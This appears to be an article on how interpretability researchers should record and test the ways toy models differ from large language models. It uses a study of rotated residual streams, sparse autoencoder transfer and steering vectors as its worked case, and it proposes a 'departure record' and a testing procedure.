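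Their explanation is that each detail breaks a symmetry, a way to change a network without changing what it does. Suppose two neurons represent two signals as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which a later layer could read just as well. But if firing rates can't be negative, the −0.71 rules out the second arrangement. The constraint determines what each neuron responds to without changing the information the neurons carry.

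Interpretability researchers can use this idea to guess which departures deserve attention. If a toy model lacks a constraint that its target has, the two may arrange the same information differently. Anyone with enough computing power can record and silence every neuron in an open-weight model, which neuroscientists can't do in a human brain. That makes it harder to excuse leaving a hypothesis from a toy model unchecked.

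### How papers disclose departures

Researchers usually disclose departures by listing what their model lacks. Elhage and colleagues went further by explaining why they removed the MLPs and calling the removal a major weakness. Gao and colleagues reported how much compute their sparse models need and the size at which interpretability became difficult. These disclosures are candid, but readers still have to work out which conclusions each limitation affects.

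The table in which Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence on induction heads is more helpful, because readers can see which kinds of model have weaker support for each claim.

Another good practice is to define what counts as a match before looking for one. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis in LLM RL* (2026) uses reduced versions of mixture-of-experts models to diagnose failures in reinforcement learning. It counts a fault as reproduced if the small and original models show the same type of anomaly, with measurements that change in the same direction and follow the same trend over time, even if the size of the change differs. Readers can see from this definition that engineers can use the small model to help recognise a fault but not to predict how severe it will be.

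A clear criterion can still be too easy to meet. In one experiment, the researchers stopped updating the model being trained, and its reward improved much less in both versions. Almost any model would stop improving if it stopped learning, so this match is weak evidence that the two models are similar. The researchers also warn that reproducing a single fault isn't enough to establish a proxy's quality.

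### A worked case: networks that differ by a rotation

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, provides a useful example because he tested the effect of one of his own simplifications. He claims that independently trained transformers of the same design compute the same function but use differently rotated coordinates in the residual stream. Rotating every vector in the stream and adjusting the matrices that read and write it wouldn't change the model's output, so the task doesn't force a feature to point in a particular direction.

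McCann started with two-layer transformers of 104,448 parameters, which process sequences of three types of bracket. At each position, the network has to give the type of the current bracket, the number of brackets still open and whether the sequence is valid so far. He trained one network normally, then trained four more with that network's input and output weights copied in and frozen. Because all five networks had the same input and output weights, any differences had to be in the layers between. He then studied nine versions of Pythia-70m, which has 71 million parameters. They were trained on ordinary text from different seeds and shared no weights.

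To compare two networks, McCann trained an SAE on the residual stream of one and applied it to the other. He measured the result with explained variance:

EV = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. If the true values are 1 and 3 and the SAE gives 3 and 1, its squared error is 4 + 4 = 8. Guessing the average, 2, gives a squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, so the SAE's score is 1 − 8/2 = −3.

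In the toys, an SAE trained on one network and applied to another scored below zero everywhere inside the network. McCann then ran both networks on the same inputs and calculated the rotation that brought the second network's activations closest to the first's. Suppose the first network represents two features as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). An SAE that reads the first feature from the first coordinate will miss it in the second network. Rotating the second network's activations 90 degrees clockwise corrects both features. After rotation, the scores rose to 0.976–0.990 in the toys. In Pythia-70m, they rose from between −2.11 and 0.75, depending on the layer, to between 0.85 and 0.99.

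The rotations also looked random. The distance between a rotation R in d dimensions and no rotation at all, I, is

‖R − I‖ = √(2d − 2·tr(R))

where tr(R), the sum of R's diagonal entries, is usually close to zero for a random rotation. The distance should then be about √(2d), which is 32.00 for Pythia's 512 dimensions. McCann measured an average of 31.99.

This is good evidence that the networks' coordinates are unrelated, but weaker evidence that the networks hold the same features, because two networks with nothing in common could also produce a random-looking rotation. The reconstruction scores are also less informative than they seem. When McCann gave the toy SAEs random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the SAEs scored 0.94–0.98, almost as high as on the rotated activations. An SAE can evidently reconstruct vectors well just because they vary in familiar directions.

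McCann ran a stricter test by checking whether each SAE latent responded at the same places in both networks. After rotation, the average correlation was 0.27–0.74 in the toy models and 0.25–0.44 in Pythia-70m. Only 15–51% of Pythia's latents, depending on the layer, had a correlation above 0.5. McCann concludes that rotation explains most of the difference between networks, which seems overstated given the Pythia figures.

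Another of his results doesn't fit the explanation well. When he trained separate SAEs on different Pythia models, almost every direction learned by one SAE closely matched a direction in another before any rotation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91–0.93. If a random rotation separated the models, it should have turned these directions too, and even the best matches would usually be below 0.2. McCann says the SAEs' output directions align while their input directions don't, but a rotation of the residual stream affects both. The SAEs might have started from the same random directions and stayed close to them, but that is only a guess.

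### Two disclosures in the same paper

McCann says in his limitations section that both kinds of model are far smaller than frontier models, which he takes to start at around 10 billion parameters, and he leaves larger models to future work. The same is true of nearly every paper about toy models. This caveat doesn't show which of his findings would change in a larger model, or why.

His disclosure about the shared weights is much more useful. He trained five more toy networks without shared weights and repeated the main comparisons. When the networks shared weights, the largest average squared difference between corresponding weights was about 0.5 with his basic alignment method and 0.26–0.30 with a refined one. Without sharing, it was 6.8–8.6, around 14 times the difference with the basic method. The reconstruction scores after rotation hardly changed, at 0.965–0.987.

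Readers can therefore tell that the claim about weights depends on the sharing and that the claim about reconstructing activations doesn't. They can also see why McCann shared the weights and how much the sharing matters. He could provide this information because the toy networks took little compute to retrain. Almost no one can afford to train two frontier models to measure the effect of size, but a researcher can still say which claims are most likely to depend on size and test them on models of intermediate size.

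### A departure record

Barez and colleagues note that the field has no widely accepted standards for evaluation, and that includes standards for disclosing departures. The record proposed below combines the better practices described so far. Each row pairs a departure with a claim it could affect, so one departure can have several rows. In this example, the toy model is McCann's main group of bracket networks, and the target is any pair of independently trained language models that share a design and have at least 10 billion parameters.

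| Property | Value in the target | Value in the toy model | Omission or distortion | Claim that depends on it | Check made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | At least 10 billion parameters | 104,448 parameters | Distortion | A rotation relates any two training runs | Nine Pythia models with 71 million parameters; nothing larger |
| Input and output weights | Separate in each run | Copied from one network and frozen | Distortion | Aligned weights differ by only about 0.5 | Five networks without sharing; the difference rose to 6.8–8.6 |
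| Input and output weights | Separate in each run | Copied from one network and frozen | Distortion | After rotation, an SAE can reconstruct another network's activations | The same five networks; scores hardly changed |
| Input and output weights | Separate in each run | Copied from one network and frozen | Distortion | Some steering vectors work in another network without correction | Pythia only, where none did |
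| Task | Predicting varied text | Labelling brackets | Distortion | After rotation, an SAE can reconstruct another network's activations | Pythia; scores of 0.85–0.99 |
| Sequence length | Thousands of tokens or more | At most 62 brackets | Distortion | The network counts open brackets at unfamiliar lengths | Training on lengths up to 48; accuracy at 50–60 fell to about 95% |
| Expert routing | Common in the largest open models | None | Omission | A rotation relates any two training runs | None |
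| Post-training | Usual | None | Omission | A rotation relates any two training runs | None; McCann cites earlier work on SAEs in chat models |

The three rows about shared weights show why a list of properties isn't enough. The same departure hardly matters for one claim, greatly changes the result for another, and has a still uncertain effect on the third. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In the toys with shared weights, one of McCann's three steering vectors worked as well in other networks as in the original, another needed about four times the strength, and the third disrupted the other networks more than the original. In Pythia-70m, all three vectors he tried changed the other models' predictions more than those of the model they came from.

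McCann attributes this change to the missing shared weights. But the Pythia experiment also used a much larger model, a different task and different vectors, so any of these could be responsible. Applying the original three vectors to the five toys without shared weights would change only one thing at a time.

The record also shows where a claim goes beyond its evidence. McCann claims in his abstract that a rotation transfers steering vectors between models. But in the experiments he reports, he applied the vectors without rotating them, and most worked poorly. These results are consistent with his explanation, but they don't show that the rotation would fix the problem.

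Writing both values side by side also makes simple mistakes easier to catch. McCann describes Pythia-70m as five times larger than his toy, but it has about 680 times as many parameters. But the record wouldn't have revealed that noise scores almost as well as real activations, because that is a weakness of the measurement, not a difference between the models. It also can't include departures that nobody has noticed, and for a closed model, many of the target's values will have to be listed as "undisclosed".

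### From the record to a procedure

The record is most useful if researchers start it before their experiments and use it to decide which experiments to run. The procedure below is part of the same proposal, and no study has tested whether it leads to more reliable conclusions.

Researchers should first state the claim and its target. "Transformers share features up to a rotation" is too vague to test, because it could be about any transformer, any layer and any standard of sharing. A better version specifies the family of models, the measurement and the result that would count against the claim. For a claim about a circuit, researchers should also state which of Trott's axes it concerns, such as the circuit's function or its position.

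Researchers should then undo the departures that are easy to undo, starting with those that most directly threaten the claim. McCann did this by training networks without shared weights. In other cases, a researcher could add MLPs, use the target's optimiser or give the model a few experts. Any work on rotations should consider the optimiser, because Adam, unlike SOAP, gives the original axes a special role. If undoing a departure changes the result, the result depends on that departure. If the result stays the same, the departure is less likely to make it fail in the target, though it could still matter at a larger size.

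Researchers should write down what their claim predicts before they examine a larger open-weight model. McCann's theory gives a number for the distance from no rotation, which in a model with 4,096 dimensions would be √8,192, or about 90.5. But unrelated models would probably give the same number. Better predictions, both of which could turn out to be false, would be that most SAE latents respond at the same places after rotation and that the reconstruction beats matched noise by a stated margin.

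A threshold is informative only if the claim could have failed to meet it. McCann set numerical thresholds before his analysis and reported his failures. His first toy network narrowly missed the target for matching the intended algorithm's output. It easily passed two tests that compared predicted and measured effects of removing components, with correlations above 0.99. He explains that these passes were practically guaranteed, because his method of prediction is mathematically equivalent to the measurement. When he used one network to predict the effects in another, the correlations fell to 0.52–0.69.

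The larger test that McCann proposes is harder than he suggests. He writes that researchers could compare any pair of open-weight models, but his claim is about models of the same design, and a rotation can relate two residual streams only if they have the same number of dimensions. Developers rarely publish two independent training runs of a model with more than 10 billion parameters. The 410-million-parameter Pythia models that Trott used would be an easier next step because nine seeds are available.

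Researchers can test only part of the claim if the target is closed. *Surrogate Fidelity* separates four kinds of agreement between a model and its stand-in. Prediction fidelity compares their outputs, and attribution fidelity compares how those outputs change when researchers remove parts of the input. Mechanistic fidelity compares how the models' internal activations respond to the same changes. Cross-level fidelity measures how well the stand-in's internal representations predict which parts of the input affect the target's output. At least some of these measurements need only the token probabilities that many developers provide, but comparing internal responses requires access to both models' internals.

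Researchers should then compare the difference between model sizes with the variation between seeds. Suppose five small models that differ only in their seed score 0.60, 0.64, 0.65, 0.66 and 0.70. Their average is 0.65 and their standard deviation is about 0.036. A larger model that scores 0.72 is about two standard deviations above that average, so chance could plausibly explain the gap. If it scored 0.90, it would be about seven above, and chance would be a poor explanation. The larger model's score also depends on its seed, so researchers should ideally train or find several models of each size. In McCann's case, the lower correlations in Pythia-70m could reflect its size, its training text or the layers he compared, and testing a series of Pythia models would help separate these explanations.

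Finally, researchers should narrow the claim to what the tests covered. For McCann's main experiment, it might read: "After a fitted rotation, an SAE trained on one run of Pythia-70m reconstructs most of the variation in eight other runs, but many of its latents respond at different places." This is much narrower than a claim about independently trained transformers in general. The next researcher can also use it to decide what to test in a larger model and to recognize which results would be surprising.
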